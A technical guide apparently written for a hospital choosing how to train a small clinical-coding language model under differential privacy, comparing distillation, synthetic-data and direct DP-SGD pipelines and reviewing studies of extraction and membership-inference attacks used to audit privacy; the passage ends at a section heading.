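A synthetic note shows the student only one next token at each point. After "the patient reported chest", the text may continue with "pain", while the teacher gave "pain" a probability of 80%, "tightness" 15% and "discomfort" 4%. Distillation passes on all of these numbers. The student usually minimises a combination of two errors:

(1 − λ) × (error on the actual next token) + λ × (distance between the teacher's and student's probabilities).

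λ sets how much weight the teacher gets.

The obvious method is to train the student on the real notes with DP-SGD while it also imitates a teacher that has learned from them. *Differentially Private Model Compression* (Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) explains why the teacher needs DP as well. Clipping limits how much a patient's note contributes through its own gradient. But if the teacher trained on that note without DP, the note also affects the teacher's probabilities for every other patient, and so every other gradient. The student's clipping and noise don't account for this indirect effect.

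The method, DPKD, therefore trains both models with DP-SGD and divides the budget between them. DPKD barely helped. On four language tests with a total ε below 4.25, the full-size BERT model averaged 85.2%. A ready-made model with half as many layers averaged 81.9% when trained directly with DP-SGD and 81.5% with DPKD.

The split budget was only part of the problem. In another test, Mireshghallah and colleagues used a teacher trained without DP, which breaks the privacy guarantee but shows how much a better teacher could help. The student's average rose only from 80.3% to 81.1%.

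### Why splitting the budget hurts at small ε

Suppose a teacher and a student both train on the notes, and the hospital wants a total ε of 1. If the ε values are simply added, each model gets 0.5 and needs about twice as much noise as a single model would. A privacy accountant that covers both runs together reduces this to about 1.4 times as much. When the noise is large, the squares of μ add up, so two runs with μ = 0.17 have a total μ of 0.24, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.

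The damage depends on how much noise there already is. The table applies the earlier worst-case progress bound to a LoRA run with 50,000 patients, 1,000 steps and a gradient of length 0.5. It shows how much of each step's progress survives the noise:

| Total ε | One model | Two models, joint accounting | Two models, simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 57% | 43% |
| 1 | 6% | 3% | 2% |

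With joint accounting, splitting the privacy budget reduces each model's progress by a fifth at ε = 8 and by half at ε = 1. The actual reductions are probably smaller, because the bound is a worst case.

The hospital could avoid splitting ε by training the teacher on half of the patients and the student on the other half. Each patient's data would then affect only one private training run, so both runs could use the full ε. But halving the number of patients also doubles the noise, so this is no better than splitting ε by simple addition.

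Privacy loss also adds up across repeated releases. If the hospital makes a synthetic dataset each year with ε = 4, patients whose notes went into two of them have a total ε of up to 8. The hospital therefore needs to record which notes go into each dataset.

### Methods that avoid the split

DistilDP, from Flemings and Annavaram, uses the whole privacy budget to train the teacher with DP. The teacher then generates synthetic text. The student combines both routes by training without noise on that text and on the teacher's probabilities for it. Its privacy guarantee again follows from post-processing.

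Another option is to train the student on data from people outside the teacher's training set. In *Private Speech Classification without Collapse* (2026), a teacher trained under DP on 20,000 private recordings, and its student trained without noise on a separate 5,000, so the privacy guarantee covers only the 20,000. A hospital could train its student on public notes, but if it used notes from 5,000 of its own patients, those patients would be unprotected.

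#### DP-OPD

Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *DP-OPD*, give the whole budget to the student. Their teacher is GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, which they leave exactly as it was after public pretraining. The student is DistilGPT-2, with 82 million. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample a batch of private records and use the start of each as a prompt.
2. With a set probability, have the student write its own continuation. Otherwise, use the real one.
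3. Compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's at each token of the continuation.
4. Update the student with DP-SGD.

The student trains on its own text because, when it is used, it has to continue text it wrote itself. If it trains only on real text, it never learns to recover from its own mistakes, and the noise from DP makes those mistakes more common.

The table compares the methods by perplexity on unseen text, where lower is better. Khadem and colleagues took all the figures except their own from Flemings and Annavaram, whose results also include the untuned student and a student trained on synthetic text alone.

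| Model and training | ε | Yelp reviews | Patent abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untuned | 0 | 65.5 | 57.4 |
| Small model, synthetic text only | 2 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
| Small model, direct DP-SGD | 2 | 48.1 | 41.8 |
| Small model, DPKD | 2 | 46.2 | 41.2 |
| Small model, DistilDP | 2 | 44.2 | 32.4 |
| Small model, DP-OPD | 2 | 41.7 | 30.6 |
| Large model, direct DP-SGD | 1 | 26.8 | 21.9 |

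Training on synthetic text alone did worse than direct DP-SGD on both datasets. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that their teacher was too small to write good enough text. The student also had to learn to predict text, which is harder to learn from synthetic examples than choosing a label. DistilDP did much better with the same kind of synthetic text, so the teacher's probabilities matter. Increasing the number of synthetic reviews from 50,000 to 400,000 also lowered DistilDP's perplexity by about 5.

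The large model outperformed every student by a wide margin, even with half the ε. If the hospital has the resources to run the large model on every note, it should use that model instead of a student.

DP-OPD's lead over DistilDP is less certain than it appears in the table. On patents, DP-OPD was trained on 200,000 texts and the other methods on 150,000. Its score of 30.6 also comes from the best of five settings, which the researchers compared on the test data. Elsewhere, the paper names a different configuration as the best, and the closest of the five settings to it scored 32.8, slightly worse than DistilDP. However, DP-OPD takes less computing power, as it needed one graphics card for two to four days and no private training of the large model.

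#### What the frozen teacher means for the guarantee

Because GPT-2 Large learned only from public web text, its probabilities use none of the privacy budget. The student's ε of 2 covers only the reviews or patents it trained on, so the student may still pick up some of what GPT-2 Large memorised about people in its pretraining data. Reviews and patents are also on the public web, so some of the "private" records may have been in that data too. This is much less likely with hospital notes.

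The guarantee holds only if the teacher has no other access to the private data. If a hospital replaced GPT-2 with a model it had fine-tuned on the same notes without DP, the software would still report ε = 2, but the number would be wrong.

A public teacher also can't pass on anything specific to the private records. Khadem and colleagues don't report the untuned teacher's perplexity or test a student that imitates that teacher on public text alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required private data. For coding, the public teacher may assign codes poorly. Training the student on its own text may also help less, because a list of codes is so short.

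### When these methods fail

If a condition appears in only three notes, the teacher can learn almost nothing about it under DP. The hospital can still ask for 1,000 synthetic notes with that condition's code, but they will contain only generic text or what the teacher learned in pretraining. The student then trains on many examples of the code and learns the wrong signs for it. Flemings and Annavaram acknowledge that their method hurts small classes most.

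**Labels stop matching the text.** In a synthetic dataset, each label is the one the hospital requested in the prompt, even if the teacher's note doesn't fit it. Short texts make this worse. If a prompt lists ten codes and the note has room for only five, the student learns to assign the other five without evidence. Some researchers have added a training penalty for text that fits the wrong label, while others found that careful tuning was enough.

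**The teacher is inaccurate.** A student mostly learns to reproduce its teacher's outputs, including the mistakes. On hospital notes, Dufour and Duncan found that one-billion-parameter students scored about the same as their three-billion-parameter teachers, so distillation didn't make up for a weak teacher. The hospital should test the teacher before training a student, and stop if the teacher misses the threshold.

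### Checks before using the small model

1. **Compare it with simpler options.** Test the teacher, the student and a small model trained directly with DP-SGD at the same total ε. Add a student trained on notes from an untuned public model. If that one does equally well, the private data added nothing.
2. **Test on real notes from new patients.** The teacher must not have trained on them. Good scores on synthetic notes show only that the student can imitate the teacher.
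3. **Compare the synthetic and real notes.** Start with their length and the number of codes. A measure called MAUVE goes further: it groups similar texts and checks whether both datasets fill the groups in the same proportions. Two samples of real notes won't score a perfect 1, so the hospital should first compare real notes with each other, using the same sample size.
4. **Have coders label some synthetic notes.** They shouldn't see the codes in the prompts. Frequent disagreement means that the labels have drifted.
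5. **Score rare codes separately.** The student may do well overall and still never assign some of them correctly.
6. **Test for leaks.** Put canaries in the teacher's training data, and then attack whatever the hospital plans to release. If that includes the synthetic notes, search them for pieces of the canaries. The guide recommends canaries with an ordinary beginning, which the teacher is likely to reproduce, and an unusual ending, which is easy to recognise.

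If the hospital publishes the results of checks on real notes, or uses them to choose between models, those checks need noise and count towards ε. For the leak test, the hospital can train a separate copy of the teacher with the canaries, so that the canaries don't affect the notes the student learns from.

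## Fine-tuning a small model with a weak guarantee or none

The hospital could also fine-tune a small model in the ordinary way, or with so little noise that ε is above 10, and rely on other safeguards to keep the notes from leaking. People who favour this option expect a more accurate model, cheaper training, notes that stay in the building, and less memorisation than in a large model.

The gain in accuracy is usually real, but the saving in compute is limited. Ordinary fine-tuning needs no separate gradient for each note and works with small batches, whereas the hospital's DP run needs batches of about 1,600 notes. This saving applies only to training, which happens once, because DP adds no compute to running the finished model.

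The hospital can do DP fine-tuning on its own machines too, so keeping the notes in-house isn't an advantage over DP. Keeping them in-house also doesn't protect patients from the people who use the model. A nurse who is allowed to open only her own patients' records could still get details about other patients from a model that has memorised them.

### Do small models memorise less?

Larger models tend to reproduce more personal data, according to *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), but they reveal some of it even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning consistently increased the amount an attacker could extract from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, but not from models with 8 to 12 billion. A small model may therefore leak less in total without being any safer for the patients whose notes the hospital uses for fine-tuning.

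Fine-tuning is risky at any model size because it uses far less data than pretraining and often goes through it several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason membership inference works much better on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones.

### How often a secret must appear before it leaks

In November 2026, Noor and colleagues published a test of four small models. They trained each with LoRA for three passes through 75,000 examples of news classification, sentence comparison (MNLI) and finding personal details in text. They then added the 800 email addresses and phone numbers described earlier.

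Each model went through training without DP, training with clipping but no noise, and DP-SGD at ε = 5 per example. The attacker could only send prompts to the finished model. The table shows the percentage of values extracted, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Training | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No DP | 0 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
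| | Clipping only | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No DP | 0.8 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| | Clipping only | 0 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | No DP | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| | Clipping only | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
| VaultGemma-1B | No DP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| | Clipping only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |
| All four | ε = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine the risk. LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B have about the same number of parameters, but with ten copies the attack extracted 64.4% of the values from one and 1.1% from the other.

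Each level of repetition used different values, so some sets could have been easier to memorise than others. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 values at several levels of repetition. The extraction rate rose from 0% with one copy of each value to 36% with five and 90% with ten.

At ε = 5, none of the 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded. Taking ten random samples per value instead of the model's single most likely answer didn't help the attacker, and further runs at ε = 3 and ε = 8 gave the same result. This is much better protection than the formal guarantee, since group privacy guarantees practically nothing for a value with 50 copies. However, the 9,600 attempts reuse the same 800 values. Only 80 of those had 50 copies, and no successes among 80 values is compatible with a true extraction rate of up to about 4% per model. Better prompts or more samples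 might also extract something.

#### There is no safe number of copies

Limiting each phone number to ten copies does not necessarily make Gemma-3-1B safe for a hospital to use, though the table might suggest it does. Noor and colleagues also trained each model, again without DP, with settings chosen for the best accuracy on validation data. In those runs, the attack extracted 93.6% of the values that appeared ten times from Gemma-3-1B and 95.8% from VaultGemma. With a single copy, it extracted an average of 29.8% from Gemma-3-1B, though this varied a lot between runs.

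The low rates in the table may therefore mean only that some models weren't trained hard enough to memorise much. VaultGemma's private pretraining evidently doesn't prevent it from memorising new data. The better settings also raised both models' MNLI scores by about six points, so a hospital that tunes its settings for accuracy could increase leakage without noticing.

Differences in training may also explain why Noor and colleagues' results conflict with those of *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025). In that study, an attack recovered 33.5% of the phone numbers that had appeared only once in the training data from a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 44.8% from Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Noor and colleagues' attack on LLaMA-3.2-1B recovered almost nothing that had appeared only once.

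#### What DP cost in accuracy

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on MNLI, where guessing would score about 33%. In the "same settings" runs, the DP models used the same learning rate and batch size as the models without DP.

| Model | Same settings, no DP | Same settings, ε = 5 | Tuned, no DP | Tuned, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 78.8 | 47.4 | 79.5 | 47.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5 | 73.8 | 87.2 | 79.2 |
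| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6 | 58.0 | 80.6 | 72.4 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1 | 32.4 | 59.9 | 36.7 |

The same-settings runs isolate the effect of DP, but they probably overstate the performance loss DP requires, because the settings didn't suit DP-SGD. Each batch held 64 of about 83,000 examples, while the earlier rule of thumb suggests about 3,000 for the same number of steps.

Tuning cut the loss to about eight points for both ordinary Gemma models. It raised VaultGemma's news classification score at ε = 5 from 47.8% to 83.3%. LLaMA didn't improve, and it isn't clear whether the model or its settings were the cause.

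Even an eight-point difference in accuracy could decide whether a model reaches the hospital's threshold, so accuracy is a serious reason to train without DP. It is a weaker reason to choose a slightly larger ε, because going from ε = 3 to ε = 8 in the tuned runs raised MNLI scores by only one or two points.

### Safeguards that add no noise

#### Clipping

Clipping alone reduced accuracy little or not at all in these tests, and sometimes improved it. It also delayed extraction considerably for LLaMA and Gemma-2. But with 50 copies, the attack still extracted every value from both, and it did better on Gemma-3 with clipping than without. Clipping limits how much each copy can change the model in one step, but many copies change it in the same direction, and no noise hides their combined effect. Clipping is an extra precaution, but it provides no DP guarantee.

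#### LoRA

Every model in Noor and colleagues' study used LoRA, so LoRA alone doesn't prevent extraction. Du, Liu and Cao (2025) reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 models in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* They planted many copies of a sentence containing a secret code. Without DP, exposure of the code reached its maximum with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which contradicts earlier reports that LoRA leaked least. In a separate membership test, the attack's AUC was 0.978 for full fine-tuning and above 0.8 for LoRA.

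Under DP, LoRA does seem to be one of the safer methods. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, compared four ways to fine-tune Pythia 1B, a model with public training data. Besides LoRA and full fine-tuning, they tested training only the last layer and prefix tuning, which trains a set of added vectors that steer the model. The table shows the average AUC of a membership attack on text that was either like or unlike the pretraining data:

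| Method | Unlike, no DP | Unlike, ε = 8 | Unlike, ε = 0.1 | Like, no DP | Like, ε = 8 | Like, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Without DP, the attack was almost perfect for every method. At ε = 8, it still worked to some extent, usually better on text that resembled the pretraining data, even if that text was not in the pretraining data itself. If the hospital chooses a model pretrained on medical text, the model should be more accurate under DP but may also leak more.

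The attack was also less successful against LoRA than against full fine-tuning when the models were of similar quality. On computer code at ε = 8, both methods reached the same perplexity, but the attack's AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning.

Marek and colleagues conclude that practical protection requires a very small ε, such as below 0.1. Their results are weak evidence for this. If a guarantee of ε = 0.1 is valid, no membership attack can have an expected AUC above e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is about 0.525 (ignoring δ). Most of the scores at ε = 0.1 are higher. Chance, other differences between the training and comparison texts, or a fault in the DP training could explain this, but leakage within the stated guarantee could not. The scores at ε = 8 may be too high for the same reasons.

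The attack also relied on a comparison model trained on other records from the same private source. An outsider would rarely have a hospital's other notes, but a former employee might. When the attacker had only the public Pythia model for comparison, the average AUC at ε = 8 was 0.51 for unfamiliar text and 0.55 for familiar text.

#### Removing duplicates and identifiers

Repetition makes extraction much easier, so the hospital should remove duplicate notes before any kind of training. Standard tools find copied documents or passages, but they will miss a phone number that appears in 20 differently worded notes. Some models also leak values that appear only once, which removing duplicates can't prevent.

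*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that how often a personal detail appeared in the training data was a poor predictor of whether a model memorised it. This is consistent with the findings of Noor and colleagues, who controlled the number of copies themselves. In ordinary data, frequent details also differ from rare ones in other ways, which can hide the effect of repetition. The hospital therefore can't find its most exposed patients just by counting how often their details appear.

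Removing identifiers also helps, but what remains can be enough to recognise a patient. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* that a brain scan without a name still contains the outline of the patient's face, which someone could match to a public photograph.

### How to audit the model

Without a meaningful guarantee, the hospital depends on attack tests to find out how much the model leaks. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, set out a method for membership inference. Adapted to the hospital, it looks like this:

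1. **Decide what the attacker can see.** This could be the predicted codes, their probabilities or the model's weights.
2. **Create several hundred canaries that resemble the most exposed records.** In a collection of photographs, these were images with wrong labels, ambiguous content or unusual subjects. The hospital could use notes with randomly chosen wrong codes. The canaries shouldn't resemble one another, or the model will learn a general pattern instead of memorising each one.
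3. **Include each canary with a probability of one half, and train the model.** Repeat this with new random choices as often as the budget allows.
4. **Run the strongest available attack, adapted to the safeguards in use.** Set it to accuse very few canaries that weren't in the training data.
5. **Calculate two rates.** The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of included canaries that the attack identifies. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of left-out canaries that it wrongly accuses.

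These rates give a lower limit for ε. In the definition of DP, let S be the set of models that lead the attack to accuse a certain canary. The probability of S is the TPR if the canary was in the training data and the FPR if it wasn't, so TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If the attack identifies 10% of the included canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio of true to false positive rates is about 100, so ε must be at least 4.6.

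#### Allowing for chance

That figure is based on the measured rates, with no allowance for sampling error. Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries and 64 models, which gives 32,000 guesses, roughly half of them about left-out canaries. An FPR of 0.1% therefore means only about 16 false positives. If the guesses are treated as independent, using 95% confidence limits for the rates reduces the lower limit for ε from 4.6 to about 4.1.

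A single model gives much weaker evidence. Suppose an attack flags 25 of the 250 included canaries and none of the 250 left out. With so few canaries, the true false positive rate could still be over 1%, so the result shows only that ε is at least about 1.5.

The FPR also limits how large an ε the audit can detect. At an FPR of 0.1%, even a perfect attack gives a lower limit on ε of only 6.9, so this test can't distinguish an ε of 10 from an ε of a million.

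#### Why average scores mislead

Many audits report an attack's average success across the whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers to compare this average with the risk for each image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified about 4% of all training images, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

They also describe an extreme case, a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person was in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a large dataset, this person hardly affects the average, so the defence passes the audit. Adding more people makes the average look even better but doesn't protect the exposed person.

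Testing a few hundred of the most exposed real records also understates the worst-case risk. The attack identified 63% of the 500 most exposed images, compared with 99.9% in the worst case. Mislabeled canaries gave a result much closer to the worst case and required only 64 models.

*LLM-CEG* (Mivule, 2026) proposes adjusting ε until a model passes both an accuracy test and an attack test. The attack test measures the attacker's average success, so a model that badly exposes a few patients could still pass.

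The hospital should test extraction separately, because membership scores are poor predictors of which records an attacker could extract. In Noor and colleagues' main comparison, a membership attack predicted extraction with an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. A simpler score based on the model's loss reached 0.69.

### DP-SGD with a very large ε

The hospital can take a middle course between ordinary training and a meaningful guarantee by running DP-SGD with only a little noise and judging the result by its audit instead of its ε. An enormous ε doesn't mean that the noise is negligible. In one of Ziller and colleagues' attack tests, a noise multiplier of 0.34 gave an ε of 8, while 0.054, about a sixth as much noise, gave an ε of 10¹².

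#### Comparison with other defences

Aerni and colleagues compared this approach with five defences that offer no guarantee:

- **HAMP** trains a model to be less confident and then scrambles the confidence scores that users see.
- **RelaxLoss** stops training from pushing the loss below a set level.
- **SELENA** trains many models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns about each record only from models that never saw it.
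- **Self-supervised learning** trains most of the model without labels. The study tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.
- **Data-free distillation** trains a student on artificial images derived from a teacher, which itself trained on the private data without DP.

All the models classified small photographs from CIFAR-10. The researchers tuned the privacy settings, where a method had any, for the best protection at an accuracy of at least 88%. The last two columns show the percentage of training images identified at an FPR of 0.1%, first with a standard attack on randomly chosen images and then with an adapted attack on canaries:

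| Defence | Accuracy | Random images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 13.4 | 100 |
| HAMP | 88.3 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9 | 2.2 | 74.1 |
| SELENA | 93.1 | 6.8 | 52.7 |
| SimCLR | 88.2 | 5.8 | 40.6 |
| MoCo | 88.4 | 2.0 | 65.0 |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4 | 1.3 | 72.2 |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | 88.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| DP-SGD, ε above 10⁸ | 91.1 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 91.9 | 4.8 | 63.2 |

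In models with about 88% accuracy, the attack identified ten times as many canaries with HAMP, the best of the other defences, as with DP-SGD. Such defences had looked better in earlier studies partly because those studies compared them with poorly tuned, much less accurate DP-SGD models.

Two of the failures are especially relevant to a hospital. Data-free distillation looked safest of the five on random images but was second worst on canaries, so training a student on artificial data gives no assurance of privacy when the teacher had no DP. SELENA leaked through near-duplicates because a record can influence the models' predictions for a similar one. Medical notes contain many near-duplicates because so much of their text is copied.

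DP-SGD also stopped protecting most of the canaries when the researchers tuned it for higher accuracy. Raising accuracy from 91.1% to 91.9% increased the share of canaries identified from 9.5% to 63.2%. Because such a small gain in accuracy can remove most of the protection, the hospital would need to audit several noise levels.

#### The argument from medical imaging

Ziller and colleagues go further and call it negligent to train on sensitive data with no DP at all. They trained models on three medical datasets and tested whether an attacker could reconstruct the training images. The scores below measure agreement with the correct answers, and 100 is perfect:

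| Task | Images | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Very large ε | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying scans | 1.3 million | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.8 (10¹²) | 71.8 |
| Finding skin lesions that need immediate treatment | 10,015 | 15.6 | 37.5 | 52.0 (10⁹) | 51.7 |
| Outlining liver tumours | 131 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 29.7 (10⁹) | 28.4 |

With a very large ε, the models did about as well as without DP. The attack reconstructed every image without DP and no images at any ε in the table. Noise can still be too weak to prevent reconstruction. At ε = 10¹⁵, the attack recovered 39% of the liver scans with an error of at most 10%.

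The result depends heavily on the type of attack. Ziller and colleagues imagined several hospitals training a model together through a central server. A malicious server could change the model and the batch size so that each gradient revealed an image almost exactly. Even a little noise disrupts that calculation. With a normal batch size on the largest dataset, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the images even without DP. A hospital that trains alone doesn't share its gradients, so the study provides little evidence about what attackers could extract from its finished model.

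Ziller and colleagues argue that patients should worry more about reconstruction than about membership inference, since someone testing for membership usually already has the record. This is reasonable for a general hospital but not for an HIV clinic. They acknowledge that their models don't protect against membership inference, and that future attacks may be more effective. They recommend a very large ε only when the alternative is no DP at all.

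Du and colleagues provide more direct evidence for text. In their GPT-2 models, an ε of 50 greatly reduced the exposure of the secret code with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and lowering ε further helped comparatively little. However, they tested only one code, and only on older models.

#### Does such a guarantee mean anything?

An ε in the thousands provides almost no formal guarantee of privacy. Ziller and colleagues themselves calculate that the theoretical limit on reconstruction at ε = 10⁹ is 100%. If the hospital called such a model "differentially private", patients would probably think they were much better protected than they are.

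Aerni and colleagues reply that the alternatives have no guarantee either, so the fair comparison is how well each method resists attacks, and DP-SGD resists them best. Real attacks usually succeed much less than the formal limit allows. With DP-SGD, the hospital can also use the same software to get a real guarantee later, for example when it has more notes.

This is a good reason to prefer a little noise to none, but not to prefer it to a moderate guarantee that also meets the accuracy threshold. With a very large ε, the protection rests entirely on the audit, which covers only the attacks that the hospital tried. The hospital should therefore report the audit results alongside ε and limit who can use the model. It should also repeat the audit when better attacks appear, although it can't take back weights it has already shared.

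## A worked decision: coding hospital discharge notes

Dufour and Duncan's November 2025 study is close enough to the hospital's problem that we can use its numbers to work through the decision. They trained classifiers on 44,778 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a research collection of de-identified intensive-care records. For each summary, the model had to decide which of the 50 most common diagnosis codes applied, with an average of 4.5 codes per summary.

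### The score and the four pipelines

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. A model that never assigned any code would get 91% of the yes-or-no decisions right. Dufour and Duncan therefore used micro-F1, which ignores correctly rejected codes. It pools the decisions for all notes and computes

micro-F1 = 2 × right / (2 × right + wrong + missed),

where "right" and "wrong" count the codes the model assigned and "missed" counts those it should have assigned but didn't. If a note has four codes and the model suggests six, three of them right, the score is 6/(6 + 3 + 1) = 0.6.

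All four pipelines ended in a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned with LoRA:

- **Direct training:** The small model trained on the real notes with DP-SGD.
- **Distillation:** Two three-billion-parameter teachers trained on the real notes, each with half of ε. One wrote synthetic notes, the other scored them for all 50 codes, and the small model learned to match the scores.
- **Synthetic notes:** One three-billion-parameter model trained with the whole of ε and wrote 44,778 notes for the small model to learn from.
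- **No DP:** The small model trained on the real notes in the ordinary way.

The table shows micro-F1 at δ = 0.00001, and the hours of training on one graphics card:

| Pipeline | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | No DP | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 | | 5–10 |
| Distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 | | 38–49 |
| Synthetic notes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 | | 14–15 |
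| Ordinary LoRA | | | | 0.521 | 3 |

A membership inference attack reached an AUC of 0.565 against the model trained without differential privacy. Against the private models, its AUC was between 0.485 and 0.512, which is no better than guessing.

The finished small model takes 13 milliseconds per note, compared with 36 for a three-billion-parameter one. One card would therefore code 50,000 notes in 11 minutes with the small model or 30 with the larger one. Dufour and Duncan cut every note short, so complete notes would take several times longer, but a hospital could still easily run the larger model.

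### Applying three thresholds

*Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, argues that the key question is whether performance falls below what the task requires. The answer here depends heavily on where the hospital sets its threshold:

| Threshold | Passes at ε = 2 | Passes at ε = 4 | Passes at ε = 6 | Passes without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
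| 0.25 | Direct | Direct, distillation | Direct, distillation | Yes |
| 0.30 | None | None | Direct, distillation | Yes |
| 0.40 | None | None | None | Yes |

At 0.25, the hospital would choose direct training at ε = 2, which has the strongest privacy guarantee of the options that pass and takes only five hours.

At 0.30, direct training passes by 0.004 in a single run, so a repeat could easily fail. Distillation passes by a wider margin but takes about 49 hours instead of 10. The hospital would have to reject both under its own rules, because both need ε = 6 and even its fallback limit is 4 per patient.

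At 0.40, no private pipeline passes at any ε tested.

### A fixed list of codes scores 0.29

Dufour and Duncan report that distillation at ε = 6 recovers 63% of the non-private performance. That figure is 0.330 divided by 0.521, which doesn't account for the public baseline. They didn't test an untuned model, but their code counts allow a rough substitute for that baseline.

Hypertension appears in 17,920 of the training notes, heart failure in 11,933 and atrial fibrillation in 11,517. If the hospital assigned the eight most common codes to every patient without reading the notes, an average of 1.84 of the eight would be right, giving a micro-F1 of 2 × 1.84/(8 + 4.5), or about 0.29.

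This list passes the 0.25 threshold. It beats every private model at ε = 2 and roughly matches the best one at ε = 4. With the list as the baseline, distillation at ε = 6 keeps about 16% of the benefit of training on the notes, and direct training keeps about 4%.

Dufour and Duncan also report the share of wrong yes-or-no decisions, from which we can work out how many codes each model suggests. The distilled model at ε = 6 suggests about 12 codes per note, of which 2.7 are right. A clerk would have to delete nine codes and add two, which is probably slower than coding the note by hand. The model without DP also gets about 2.7 right, but suggests only six.

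The private models did learn something. Macro-F1, which averages the scores of the individual codes, was 0.257 for direct training at ε = 2, while assigning the same codes to every patient could not score above about 0.17. DP lowered the scores of some codes much less than others. For coronary atherosclerosis, direct training at ε = 6 scored 0.66, compared with 0.78 without DP and 0.39 for assigning the code to everyone. The hospital could therefore set a threshold for each code and let a private model suggest only the few codes that pass.

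The small model learned much less from the synthetic notes. At ε = 6, it scored 0.59 for hypertension and 0.23 for acid reflux, compared with 0.57 and 0.22 for simply assigning those codes to every patient.

### The larger model did better at the same ε

Dufour and Duncan conclude that using the three-billion-parameter teachers directly would bring no gain in accuracy, because the students scored at least about as well. At a total ε of 6, the teacher had 0.321 and the student 0.330. But the teacher that assigned codes had used only half of that ε. A hospital that put this teacher into service wouldn't need the other one, which only wrote synthetic notes, so its total ε would be 3. Here are the same results arranged by the ε that each classifier used:

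| ε | One billion parameters, direct training | Three billion parameters, teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.282 |
| 3 | | 0.321 |
| 4 | 0.279 | |
| 6 | 0.304 | |

The larger model scored higher at ε = 3 than the smaller one at ε = 6. With a threshold of 0.30, the hospital could halve ε by training the larger model for about 30 hours and running it on every note. This is the study's best evidence for choosing a larger model, but each setting was run only once, and the two sizes had different learning rates and clipping limits.

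The first row is also the study's only result for a strong privacy guarantee, because all four pipelines have a total ε above 1. The teacher in that row had an ε of 1 and scored well below the fixed list.

### Problems with the numbers

#### Notes and patients

The privacy guarantee covers a single note, but the 44,778 training notes come from 39,540 admissions, and some patients were admitted more than once. Patients with several notes therefore have a higher formal ε than the stated one. According to *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), a commonly used version of MIMIC-III has 52,723 notes from 41,126 patients. Keeping one note per patient would leave 78% of those notes and raise the noise by about 28% at the same ε.

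Dufour and Duncan split the data by admission, so a patient with two admissions could appear in both the training and the test notes. Any such overlap would make the models look slightly more accurate and the membership attack look slightly weaker.

#### Notes cut to 512 tokens

The average note had 2,993 tokens, but the models read only the first 512, or 17% of the average note. Discharge summaries usually list the final diagnoses near the end, so the models' input probably left out many of them.

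This may be one reason even the model without DP scored only 0.521. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, fine-tuned models of similar size on MIMIC-III without DP. On the 50 most common codes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.694 and a 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.726. Their list also included procedure codes, so the comparison isn't exact, but a well-trained small model can clearly do much better than 0.521. Reading whole notes might raise the private scores too, though these experiments don't show by how much.

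#### Training settings

Dufour and Duncan used the largest batches that fit in 48 GB of memory, but these batches may still be too small for DP-SGD. They also did little tuning and ran each setting once. Better training would probably raise the private scores, and repeated runs might change the order of pipelines whose scores differ by only 0.01, such as direct training and distillation at ε = 4.

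#### A weak attack

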